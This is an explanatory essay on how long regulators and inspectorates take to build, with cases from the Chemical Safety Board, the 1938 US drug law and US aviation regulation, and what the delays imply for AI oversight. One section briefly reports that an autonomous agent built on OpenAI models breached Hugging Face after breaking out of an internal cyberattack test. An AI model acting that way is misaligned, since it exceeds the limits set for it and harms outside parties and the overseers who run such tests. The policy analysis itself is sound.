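# How long it takes to build regulators, testing bodies and international inspectorates, and what this implies for AI

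## What a lead time is and how its stages add up

Governments control dangerous technologies through regulators that license reactors or drugs, inspectorates that visit airfields and factories, and treaty organisations whose staff cross borders to check what states have declared. Each of these institutions needs legal powers, a budget, people who understand the technology, and methods those people agree on. Very little of this exists when a government decides to act. An institution's lead time is the time from the decision to build it until it does its job at the needed scale. Lead times matter more than usual for artificial intelligence (AI) because the systems keep changing while the institution is being built.

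### A law is not yet a regulator

The US Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. The Board investigates accidental chemical releases and recommends changes, though it cannot fine anyone. It began operations on 5 January 1998, more than seven years after the law passed, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Celebrates 25th Anniversary* (2023).

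The General Accounting Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, attributed the gap to "funding constraints" in *Chemical Safety Board* (2000). The Environmental Defense Fund's *National Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Created* (1997) reported at the start of November 1997 that President Clinton had just signed the Board's funding into law. Senator Frank Lautenberg had pushed for the money after other agencies made slow progress on a New Jersey accident that killed five workers. The Board opened about two months after it was funded.

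The Board was still building its capacity after it opened. GAO (1999) told Congress that by the end of March 1999 the Board had started 11 full-scale investigations and closed two, which had taken about 9 and 11 months. The Board then stopped opening new investigations. In June 2000, 10 of the 18 posts planned for its investigations office were vacant, and GAO recorded that hiring one person took six months or longer. The Board expected to have 40 staff by the end of that fiscal year, but GAO (2008) counted 39 in January 2008.

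### Five dates

Anyone who asks how long the Board took to build can get an answer of seven years, or ten, or more, depending on which event counts as the end. Five dates keep the answers apart:

- *Trigger*: the event or judgement that puts the creation of an institution on the political agenda.
- *Mandate*: the date on which a statute, treaty or executive decision gives the institution its authority and tasks.
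- *First operation*: the first licence, review, test or inspection.
- *Working scale*: the point at which the institution handles its normal caseload on time with its own qualified staff.
- *First correction*: the reform that follows its first exposed failure.

The Board received its mandate in 1990 and began operating in 1998. Its first correction came in 2000, when its members took a share in decisions that the chairman had claimed for himself. It may never have reached working scale. EHS Today's *GAO Calls for CSB Management, Oversight Improvement* reported that, ten years after opening, the Board had still not fully addressed recommendations that it investigate more of the accidents within its remit. In 2023 its chairperson was still talking about a long-standing backlog of reports.

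### The stages in between

Eight stages lie between the trigger and working scale: legislation or negotiation, money, leadership, recruitment, training, methods and standards, legal access, and first cases.

Legislation alone can take years, while AI capabilities improve significantly from month to month (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In the United States, a statute often leaves an agency to write detailed rules afterwards, which is also slow. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) puts the time at almost five years for economically significant rules that began with an advance notice and also needed an analysis of their effect on small businesses. These were probably harder rules to begin with. Congress can set deadlines, but agencies missed 1,400 of them in ten years, nearly half of all those in law, according to an R Street Institute count presented in Kosar's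 *Federal Agencies Missed 1,400 Regulatory Deadlines* (2015).

GAO's *Implementation* (1981) has unusually good measurements of the middle stages. It followed six agencies that the Carter administration had created or reorganised, and counted months from congressional approval of each plan. All six took between 9 and 30 months to get the staff they needed. Four took 13 to 29 months to set up payroll, accounting and similar systems. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had no confirmed director for 10 months and no complete top team for 23 months. These figures exclude the time taken to draft and approve the plans. The agencies mostly inherited functions, and often posts, from older ones.

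The audit traces how one delay caused the next. The Federal Labor Relations Authority, which handles disputes between the government and its employees' unions, waited 11 months for a General Counsel. Without one it could not issue its final regulations on time, hire key field managers or organise its regional offices. Investigators could look into complaints of unfair labour practices, but nobody had the power to dispose of them, and by midyear more than 1,000 cases had piled up. An agency therefore needs its leaders in place before it can issue rules, hire field staff and decide cases.

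Other dependencies are logical. An agency cannot pay staff before it has money or train people it has not hired, and new inspectors need time to qualify before they can work alone. Inspectors also cannot demand a company's records until a law or agreement gives them the right.

Legal access is easy to overlook because a body can look finished without it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found governments that could evaluate AI models but had no authority to act on the results. Except where EU law or South Korea's 2025 Framework Act applied, developers had almost no obligations before releasing a model. Hiring more engineers would not help these governments, because the stage they are missing is legal.

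Some stages can overlap. A small core team can write test methods while the agency is still recruiting, and a treaty can provide for a preparatory commission, a temporary body that hires and trains staff before the treaty takes effect. For the Carter agencies, the White House budget office started planning for staff, money and offices only around the time Congress approved each plan, and GAO saw no reason why that work could not begin earlier.

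An institution can even start its first cases while it is still developing its methods, but those cases then run under incomplete rules. In mid-2000, two and a half years after it began investigating, the Chemical Safety Board was still revising its criteria for choosing which accidents to investigate, and its interim protocol had no rules on conflicts of interest.

A slow stage does not always delay the institution. The Labor Relations Authority relied on other departments for some administrative services until 26 months after approval, and was short of office space for its first year. It lost time and morale to both problems but could work around them, which it could not do when the General Counsel's post was vacant.

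### The arithmetic

Project schedulers have a standard way to handle this. GAO's *Ten Best Practices* defines the critical path as "the path of longest duration through the sequence of activities". The *float* of an activity is the amount by which it can slip before the finish date moves. Applied to an institution:

finish of a stage = its own duration + the latest finish among the stages it must wait for

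lead time = the finish of the last stage

latest safe start = expected date of need − lead time

This example uses a hypothetical testing body and invented durations. The law grants the body legal access on the day it passes, so the table has no separate row for access. Training and methods development both begin when recruitment ends and run in parallel.

| Stage | Months | Must wait for | Finishes in month |
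|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | 18 | the decision to build | 18 |
| Money | 4 | legislation | 22 |
| Leadership | 5 | money | 27 |
| Recruitment | 9 | leadership | 36 |
| Training | 12 | recruitment | 48 |
| Methods | 15 | recruitment | 51 |
| First cases, up to working scale | 6 | training and methods | 57 |

The stages add up to 69 months, but the lead time is 57 months because the 12 months of training happen during the 15 months of methods work. If the government expects to need the body in January 2032, the latest safe start is April 2027. If training and methods work had to run one after the other, the latest safe start would have been April 2026, which has already passed.

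Training has three months of float here, so halving it with a crash course saves no time. Speeding up the work on methods saves three months at most, because training then becomes the bottleneck. The government would save much more by finding the money, appointing the leaders and recruiting the staff under existing powers while the bill is still in the legislature. Those three stages together take 18 months, as long as the legislation, so the lead time would fall from 57 months to 39.

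The formula is only as accurate as the dates in it, and for AI the date of need is very uncertain. A prudent planner would also subtract extra time for delays.

### How fast AI has been moving

The usual yardstick for AI progress is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. If that trend held through a lead time of three years, the horizon would grow about 330-fold. The estimate depends on the tasks used. METR's older set gave a doubling time of 165 days, which would mean growth of about 100-fold over the same three years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's Q4 update, describes capabilities that are still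 rising quickly and are getting harder to measure.

AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks examining the AI company Anthropic and estimated that since October 2025 benchmark scores for its models had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also cannot check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

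The doubling time in these curves looks fairly solid, but it is less clear what a doubling means for work outside a benchmark. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. METR's newest tests included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing an evaluation, and METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable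 Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of real research tasks AI can handle grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend would predict.

Naam may well be right about messy work. But even if progress ran at half of METR's January rate, the horizon would grow roughly 18-fold in three years. An institution that took that long to build, and was designed around the AI systems of the first year, would face quite different ones when it opened.

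### What the cases can and cannot support

The historical record is skewed because it consists mostly of famous institutions that survived, most of them American. Kelly's *Paths to an AI Agency*, a student project on how US agencies come about, covers 13 cases and finds that governments usually assemble agencies from existing units, often after a crisis. Such agencies start with some staff, so a body built from nothing could take longer.

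Survival also skews the sample. A body that is abandoned before it opens has no date of first operation and drops out of the averages, which makes lead times look shorter than they are. Research by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, offers a partial check. It interviewed 35 people involved in creating six British public bodies, and its lessons also draw on the Independent Commission on Civil Aviation Noise, which the government abolished within three years. Between 2 and 12 new public bodies appeared each year from 2000 to 2023, and the government abolished many more than it created, according to a news report on the same research, *Labour's new public bodies are likely to come at a high cost*. GAO's sample of six agencies is skewed towards longer lead times, since the auditors chose them partly because they had already written about startup problems at some of them. The ranges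 from samples like these are useful for planning, but the averages are of little use.

There is also no agreed measure of when a regulator has become effective. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores oversight bodies on their mandate, independence, powers and resources, but a body could score well on all four and still miss a dangerous product. The British communications regulator Ofcom was formed by merging five older bodies and opened in 2003. The National Audit Office's *The creation of Ofcom* (2006) judged the merger a significant achievement. The auditors also criticised the lack of any measures at the outset for judging its success, according to Public Finance's *Ofcom shows how mergers should work* (2006). Deciding when a regulator has reached working scale is therefore always partly a judgement, and a date for it means little without the test used, such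 as whether a backlog was cleared, a deadline was met, or a certain share of inspections was done by the institution's own staff.

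## How institutions get their mandate, before or after a crisis

Getting a mandate depends more on politics than on management. Experts have usually described the problem years before a government acts, and often somebody has already drafted a law. Political scientists therefore ask why governments act on known problems when they do.

### Policy windows and focusing events

Many accounts of how institutions get their mandate start from John Kingdon's 1984 book on agenda setting in Washington. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises his argument. Kingdon described three streams of activity. The problem stream contains the conditions competing for policymakers' attention, and the policy stream contains the solutions people are promoting. The politics stream consists of party strength, interest groups and what politicians take to be the national mood. When a problem,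 a solution and favourable politics come together, a *policy window* opens, and advocates have a short time to push their proposal through.

Most of the time, there is no opening to change policy. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's 1993 argument that "policy monopolies" keep a policy area unchanged for long periods. These monopolies are stable arrangements that control how an issue is defined and which institutions can deal with it.

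Statistics about a problem often fail to open a policy window. Kingdon thought that problems needed a push, and he called one kind of push a *focusing event*. In 1997 the political scientist Thomas Birkland narrowed the definition so that researchers could measure these events. His "potential focusing event" is sudden and relatively rare, and it does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. It affects a definable place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland called it "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract.

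Crises draw attention much more reliably than they produce new law. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he studied changed the dominant issues in their policy area. But DeLeo and colleagues point out that school shootings in the United States take over the agenda and seldom change policy. They also cite O'Donovan's finding that single events tend not to open windows for policy change, which open as experience with a problem accumulates. Even when a legislature does act, the new statute may only increase funding for existing programmes.

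Birkland's 2019 conference draft, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, called his earlier theory incomplete and argued that an event can break a deadlock or accelerate a trend but cannot create a policy by itself. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill fits this well. Congress had already been deadlocked for a long time when the spill happened in 1989, and the spill ended the deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

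### The 1938 drug law

In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin (2007) write that scholars of regulation now commonly say new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. They describe this view as an alternative to capture theory, which holds that regulation serves the industries it covers. Their examples of triggers include Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* and the Bhopal gas leak. Their own case study is the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which at first sight seems to fit the pattern better than most laws.

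In 1937 a Tennessee company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a valuable new drug. The solvent was poisonous, and the company had not tested it for safety. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* puts the death toll at 105. According to the FDA, the public outcry reshaped the drug provisions of a bill that had stalled for five years and pushed the bill through Congress.

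Cavers gives a less tidy account in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. He was a law professor who had helped draft the original bill, and he admitted that this made him a biased judge. Drafting began in late March 1933, more than four years before the deaths. Rexford Tugwell, the Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, got President Roosevelt's approval and assembled a group of FDA officials, department lawyers and three outside experts, who finished a bill in under three months. Congress then took five years, from 12 June 1933 to 13 June 1938, and went through five principal versions.

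Cavers saw little reason during those years to doubt that some law would pass, and the dispute was over its contents. Makers of patent medicines wanted to stop the FDA from seizing a misbranded product in many places at once. Apple growers, whose fruit carried residues of lead and arsenic sprays, wanted courts to be able to overrule the government's scientists on safe limits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lobbied to keep its control over advertising, and in June 1936 the House killed that year's bill on this question alone, by 190 votes to 70.

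Rushing in 1933 may have slowed the bill later. The drafters wanted to introduce it before a special session of Congress closed, so they met the food and drug trades but showed them no text. Their approach aroused a hostility that never entirely went away. Cavers later thought the bill would probably have moved faster if they had finished the draft, circulated it and waited.

The disaster's clearest effect on the bill was to add a requirement for safety clearance before sale. The FDA recovered nearly all of the 240 gallons of elixir that the company had distributed, but its only legal ground was that an "elixir" had to contain alcohol and this one did not. The 1933 bill would have given the FDA a better ground for seizure, but Cavers thought the deaths could easily have happened anyway. Before the end of 1937, Senator Royal Copeland, the bill's sponsor, introduced a separate measure that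 required a drug's maker to obtain an official finding that it was not unsafe before selling it across state lines, unless experts already recognised it as safe. The Senate passed this measure without debate on 5 May 1938, and a House version of it went into the final Act.

The older disputes continued much as before. In early 1938, only months after the deaths, Congress left food and drug advertising with the FTC. On 1 June the House passed a version of the bill with court-review rules so damaging that the Secretary of Agriculture had said he would rather keep the old law. Negotiators from the two chambers then softened those rules.

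The deaths therefore led to the new-drug clause in well under a year, and may also have hurried the final vote. Nobody can say how much longer the bill would have taken without them. But most of the Act came from officials who had learned the weaknesses of the 1906 law by enforcing it and had put their remedies into a bill four years before the elixir went on sale.

The new clause also closely fitted the last disaster, since it required evidence that a drug was safe but not that it worked. Cavers knew that a drug harmless in itself could still kill, and gave the example of Banbar, a weed extract that would be fatal to a diabetic who took it in place of insulin. The requirement to prove effectiveness came only after the thalidomide disaster.

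### Which stages a crisis shortens

The 1938 mandate went to the FDA, which already had staff, so Congress did not have to create an agency as well as a law. *Commemorating the 80th anniversary* (Junod, 2018) describes how the 1906 law had relied on government chemists to find violations by testing products. By the 1930s the FDA had scientists and facilities that the FTC could not match. The staff still had to learn to review drugs before sale, which was a different job from seizing bad ones afterwards.

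Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) quickly after the attacks of September 2001, but the agency then had to recruit and train a federal workforce to screen airline passengers. Mass hiring is easier for routine work such as screening bags than for work that needs scarce specialists, so the TSA is a poor guide to how fast a government could staff an AI inspectorate.

Britain took the stages in a different order when it regulated research on human embryos. An inquiry chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock came first, followed by a voluntary licensing body and later by a statutory authority established by Parliament. This order takes longer to produce a statute, but it lets people try out the rules on real cases while politicians are still arguing. A voluntary body, however, has no legal power over a laboratory that refuses to cooperate.

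The invented testing body from the previous section shows how much a crisis might save. Legislation took 18 of its 57 months. Suppose that a disaster cuts this to 2 months and changes nothing else:

| What is ready when the disaster happens | Months from disaster to working scale |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41 |
| Money, leaders and recruited staff | 23 |
| The above, with trained staff and agreed methods | 8 |

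The legislature acts equally fast in every row, so the difference of 33 months comes entirely from work done before the disaster. The real figures would vary, and the slow hiring at the Carter-era agencies suggests that recruitment could take longer than the nine months assumed here. A crisis might loosen budgets and hiring rules, which would help with recruitment, but it would help less with training because inspectors would still have to learn the work.

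Preparation is also political. Kelly found that many of the US agencies created in a crisis had long-running social or political movements behind them. Larger agencies also caused confusion when their scope was unclear, and legislators in a hurry have less time to define it.

Opponents can prepare as well. Birkland describes how, after an event, they try to slow the process until alarm has faded and people start to notice the drawbacks of acting. The apple growers were well organised both before and after the elixir deaths.

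### From the Hugging Face breach to the autumn bills

On 21 July 2026 the AI company OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. The breach began in an internal test of the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The breach comes close to Birkland's definition because it was sudden, affected an identifiable community and pointed to worse harm in future, but it was far less shocking to the public than a hundred deaths from a medicine.

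| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 April | House members introduce a package of more than 20 earlier AI proposals |
| June | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan release a draft of a federal AI law |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the breach |
| 23 July | Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
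| 29 September | President Trump and six technology executives sign a White House accord |
| 4 October | Trump names Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force" |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
| 19 November | Trahan outlines a revised version of her bill with Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act |

The executive branch acted in ten weeks because it did not ask for a law. The accord that tech firms signed is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026) reported Clayton's appointment. The accord and the appointment can help an institution get started, but neither gives an inspector the right to enter a company and examine a model.

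Congress had draft legislation before the disclosure, including the June text that the FRONTIER Act grew out of, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains. The Kill Switch Act appeared two days after OpenAI's announcement, but it may not cover the Hugging Face breach that made it topical. The bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents that occur in structured testing, while the breach began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The testing exclusion may be deliberate, since developers have to be able to provoke dangerous behaviour in tests. But once a model breaks into another company's systems, the test is no longer contained, and the bill as introduced does not deal clearly with that case.

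By late November, four months after the disclosure, the bill was still in committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress arrived in January. That would be very fast by the standards of 1938, but Birkland looks for an event's effects over the following two years, here until July 2028.

The election may matter more than the breach. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In Kingdon's terms, the politics stream has shifted. But the firm still considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain, because the president and the new majorities come from different parties.

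There are also signs of the rivalry that held up the drug bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. AI safety also competes with other AI issues for attention. A November scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia strengthened a push for stricter export controls, and leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Attention to AI can therefore lead to a law on exports without giving any safety inspector a mandate.

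House members also launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. The caucus could be useful if its members have worked out before an incident what they would want to change. It has no inspectors and would rely on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community.

### Whether international bodies need a catastrophe

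International institutions have a harder time getting a mandate than national ones, because no single legislature can create them. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) argues that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". The League of Nations followed the First World War, and the United Nations followed the Second. He links the International Atomic Energy Agency to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the modern taboo on chemical weapons to the trenches of the First World War.

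These examples show that crises often come before institutions, but not that institutions need crises. Chesterman himself notes that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer was agreed swiftly, and that climate change still gets too little action despite a fairly clear scientific consensus. A catastrophe can also create a taboo without creating a body to enforce it. Even in his strongest case, the chemical weapons inspectorate opened some eight decades after the gas attacks at Ypres.

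His pessimism about AI is better supported than the general rule. States do not agree on what the danger is, and at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024 there was "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious institution. A few companies also make many of the important decisions. A disaster could make states willing to create and fund such an institution, but it would not settle what inspectors should measure or persuade rival states to let them in.

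Governments have founded AI bodies without waiting for a disaster. After the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, they launched safety institutes on several continents. Chesterman notes that two years later Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, and that the organisers of the 2025 summit had replaced "safety" with "action" in its title. Starting early gave these institutes time to hire and develop methods, but it did not protect them from changing political priorities.

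## How the United States built aviation inspection, 1926 to 1958

American aviation got its first federal regulator largely because the industry asked for one. *FAA History* records that President Woodrow Wilson proposed in 1919 that the Commerce Department license pilots and inspect aircraft, but Congress took no action. By the mid-1920s the industry's leaders believed that aviation could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Federal Aviation Administration and Its Predecessor Agencies*.

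In late 1925 a presidential board under the banker Dwight Morrow reported on aviation policy, and President Calvin Coolidge sent its recommendations to Congress with his full support. He signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. The historian Nick Komons's *Bonfires to Beacons*, quoted in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)*, credits much of the Act to Coolidge's political skill.

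The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Secretary of Commerce, Herbert Hoover, responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft, investigating accidents and running navigation aids along the air routes. It also required him to promote the industry he was regulating. Hoover gave the work to a new Aeronautics Branch in his department.

### From statute to first inspection

William MacCracken, a lawyer and former Army pilot who had helped to draft the Act, took office as the Branch's first head on 11 August 1926, less than 12 weeks after it became law. Hoover wanted existing bureaus to do as much of the work as possible, and only two of the Branch's five main units were its own, according to *The First Federal Aviation Regulator*, a publication of the Branch's present-day successor, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The Bureau of Lighthouses housed the unit that lit the airways,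 the Bureau of Standards did research, and the Coast and Geodetic Survey made maps. Congress also let the President lend Army Air Corps officers to the Commerce Department for up to a year.

On 7 December 1926, less than seven months after the Act, Inspector Ralph Lockwood carried out the first official airworthiness inspection, testing a Stinson Detroiter before its delivery to a Canadian customer. The first regulations took effect on 31 December, after many conferences with pilots, manufacturers and the armed forces. They filled 45 pages, according to General Aviation News (2011).

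The rules applied to people who were already flying, and the Branch could not have examined them all at once. It gave pilots, mechanics and aircraft owners until 1 March 1927, later extended to 1 May, to apply for licences. According to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, those who applied in time could continue as before until 1 July while the Branch processed the applications, and those who did not risked a $500 fine.

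### How type certification worked

A type certificate approves a design, which saves the regulator from analysing every aircraft built to it. *The First Federal Aircraft Type Certificate* sets out the procedure as it stood in 1927:

1. The manufacturer submitted drawings, descriptions of the engine and structure, and a stress analysis signed by the responsible engineer.
2. The Branch's engineers examined the design.
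3. An inspector checked that the aircraft matched the approved design.
4. The aircraft went through flight tests. From October 1927 a company pilot flew it first and a federal inspector second.
5. The Secretary of Commerce issued the certificate. Every quarter the manufacturer then had to swear that no aircraft under construction deviated from its terms, and any change to the design needed approval.

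Manufacturers could skip all this, but then each aircraft they built had to pass the same analysis and tests individually.

On 31 January 1927 the Buhl company applied for certification of its Airster, a three-seat biplane. It received Type Certificate No. 1 on 29 March, 57 days later. John Hosch, an engineer two years out of MIT, signed the certificate for the Branch. He died the next month after an aeroplane accident while on duty. On 6 April MacCracken received the first pilot licence, after Orville Wright turned it down because he no longer flew.

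The Branch was short of both staff and money that year. In October it published a handbook of minimum engineering standards, so that manufacturers knew in advance what its engineers would look for. The numbers then rose quickly, according to the FAA's historical chronology:

| Fiscal year, ending 30 June | Branch budget | Type certificates issued to date |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | $550,000 | 9 |
| 1928 | $3,791,500 | 47 |
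| 1929 | $5,575,400 | 170 |

The budgets also paid for beacons and radio stations, so they are a poor guide to the cost of inspection. The inspectors' workload is easier to estimate. The country had 3,659 licensed pilots in October 1928, and by the following June the Branch had cut its inspection districts from eleven to nine. That works out to roughly 400 pilots per district, and the inspectors also dealt with aircraft and mechanics. Alaska got one visit a year until it received its first full-time inspector in July 1934.

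After this growth, the Branch's spending fell from about $10.4 million in fiscal 1932 to $5.2 million in fiscal 1934. In 1933 it cut the staff of its regulation service by 15%, put fourteen aircraft into storage and told most applicants to travel to the inspectors.

The early aviation regulations had a weak legal basis. For a decade, various officials had issued them without any central system, and some rules existed only in office correspondence. Courts might not have enforced most of them, because the Air Commerce Act gave the power to issue regulations to the Secretary of Commerce, and other officials had signed them. The staff knew this but had too much routine work to fix it. Two outside legal experts began a revision in July 1936, and the new code took effect in November 1937.

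The licensing rules also covered only part of American flying. The Act offered registration to eligible aircraft "if the owner requests" (text reproduced in the Eno Center for Transportation's *1926 Air Commerce Act*, 2023), and the 1926 regulations required licences only for aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce. Until December 1941, pilots in some states could fly without a federal licence if they stayed within the state and off the federal airways.

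### The reorganisations of 1934, 1938 and 1940

In July 1934 the Branch became the Bureau of Air Commerce. The new name mostly reflected a change that had already happened, as the Branch had taken over the airways work from the Bureau of Lighthouses. An amendment to the Act in June 1934 mattered more, because it let the Secretary compel witnesses to testify about accidents and required him to publish a probable cause whenever somebody was killed or seriously hurt.

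A crash soon exposed a conflict of interest that these powers could not resolve. On 6 May 1935 a Transcontinental and Western Air (TWA) airliner crashed near Atlanta, Missouri, killing five of the eight people aboard, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The Bureau blamed a bad weather forecast and misjudgements by the pilot and TWA's ground staff. In June 1936 a Senate committee under Royal Copeland, who also sponsored the drug bill, blamed faulty navigation aids. The Bureau ran those aids, so it had investigated an accident that its own equipment might have caused.

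The Civil Aeronautics Act of June 1938 moved civil aviation out of the Commerce Department and into a new Civil Aeronautics Authority. A five-member board within the Authority wrote the safety rules and regulated fares and routes, an Administrator ran the airways, and a separate three-member Air Safety Board investigated accidents.

The Cutting crash helped this law pass, but the main dispute was about economics. Senator Pat McCarran had introduced his first bill for an independent aviation commission in March 1934, more than a year before the crash, and it did not deal with safety. Members of Congress introduced more than 30 bills on the subject before one passed. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways, to control the airlines as well, and he changed his mind only in early 1938.

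The 1938 structure lasted two years. Roosevelt said its lines of responsibility needed clarifying, and it probably did not help that the five-member board and the whole agency had the same name. In June 1940 his reorganisation divided the work between two bodies:

- The *Civil Aeronautics Board* (CAB) wrote safety rules, investigated accidents and regulated the airlines' business.
- The *Civil Aeronautics Administration* (CAA), back in the Commerce Department, certified aircraft and pilots and ran air traffic control.

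The plan made it clearer who was in charge of what, but it also abolished the Air Safety Board, so accident investigators once again worked for a body whose rules might have contributed to the accidents. The House voted against the plan, but it survived because the Senate approved it by 46 votes to 34.

### Who controls the airspace

Air traffic control had begun as a private service. In November 1935 the Bureau of Air Commerce agreed that the country needed a uniform system but had no money for one, so it persuaded the airlines to start it. They opened a control centre at Newark on 1 December and two more the following spring. The Bureau took over all three in July 1936 and hired fifteen of their employees as the first federal controllers.

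Twenty years later, traffic had outgrown the system. Controllers kept aircraft flying under instrument rules apart, but pilots flying under visual rules had to watch for other aircraft themselves. Between 1950 and 1955, the United States had 65 mid-air collisions. A study group appointed by President Dwight Eisenhower concluded in December 1955 that the need for better traffic management had become critical, and a House subcommittee opened hearings on 25 June 1956.

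Five days later two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Both were flying under visual rules in uncongested airspace, so better equipment at busy airports would not have kept them apart. The CAA had no power to require controlled flight regardless of the weather.

The 1940 split made this hard to fix. In December 1957 the CAA designated all airspace above 24,000 feet over the continental United States as a control area, but in clear weather military and private pilots could still fly there without contacting a controller. Only the CAB could change that rule, and it did not do so until May 1958, nearly two years after the Grand Canyon collision, and then only for selected routes.

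Eisenhower's adviser Edward Curtis recommended a single independent aviation agency in May 1957. That August, Congress set up a temporary board to modernise the airways and asked for a plan for the permanent agency by January 1959. Two collisions between military jets and airliners, in April and May 1958, killed 61 people. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill for a Federal Aviation Agency the day after the second collision, and Eisenhower signed it on 23 August.

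The new agency, today's FAA, took over the CAA's organisation and was fully operating by 31 December. It could make safety rules and control military as well as civil flights. The CAB still investigated accidents, so the agency did not make the final judgement on its own mistakes. The Grand Canyon collision made the reform more urgent, but the study that led to the new agency had already started, and the law came almost 26 months after the collision.

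### Letting others do the inspecting

The regulator never had enough staff to examine everything itself, and from the beginning it authorised outsiders to act for it, a practice called delegation. In February 1927 the Branch published a list of 57 private doctors who could examine pilots, and the FAA counts them as its first designees. There were 188 by October.

For years the government delegated little beyond medical examinations. In March 1933 the Branch let engine manufacturers run endurance tests on their own premises instead of shipping each new engine to Washington. In 1940 the CAA began letting qualified private pilots test applicants for licences, so its inspectors could spot-check trainees rather than examine each one. For example, if an inspector can give 300 tests a year, he or she can cover 3,000 by checking one in ten of those the private pilots give.

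As aviation grew during and after the war, the CAA extended delegation to manufacturing, appointing people from the aircraft industry as factory inspectors from 1946. By mid-1948 it had 9,965 designees for its safety work, most of whom examined pilots and other airmen. Congress confirmed in 1950 that the CAA could delegate tests, inspections and the issuing of certificates. From 1951, makers of small aircraft could apply to supply the information on which the CAA based its certification.

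Designs were also becoming harder to assess. The Boeing 247 received its type certificate 36 days after its first flight in 1933. The Boeing 707 took nine months in 1958 and the Douglas DC-8 took fifteen. Manufacturers spent much of that time on testing, but the regulator's staff had to understand the results.

The Boeing 737 MAX showed what can happen when nobody at the regulator has a good enough understanding of the aircraft it certifies. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. By then the FAA relied on Boeing employees to approve much of the company's design work on the agency's behalf.

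The inquiries disagreed about how far to blame delegation. In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's certification work independently. In January 2020 a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary judged the delegation system sound and recommended keeping it. That September the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee went further than the panel, condemning excessive delegation and conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

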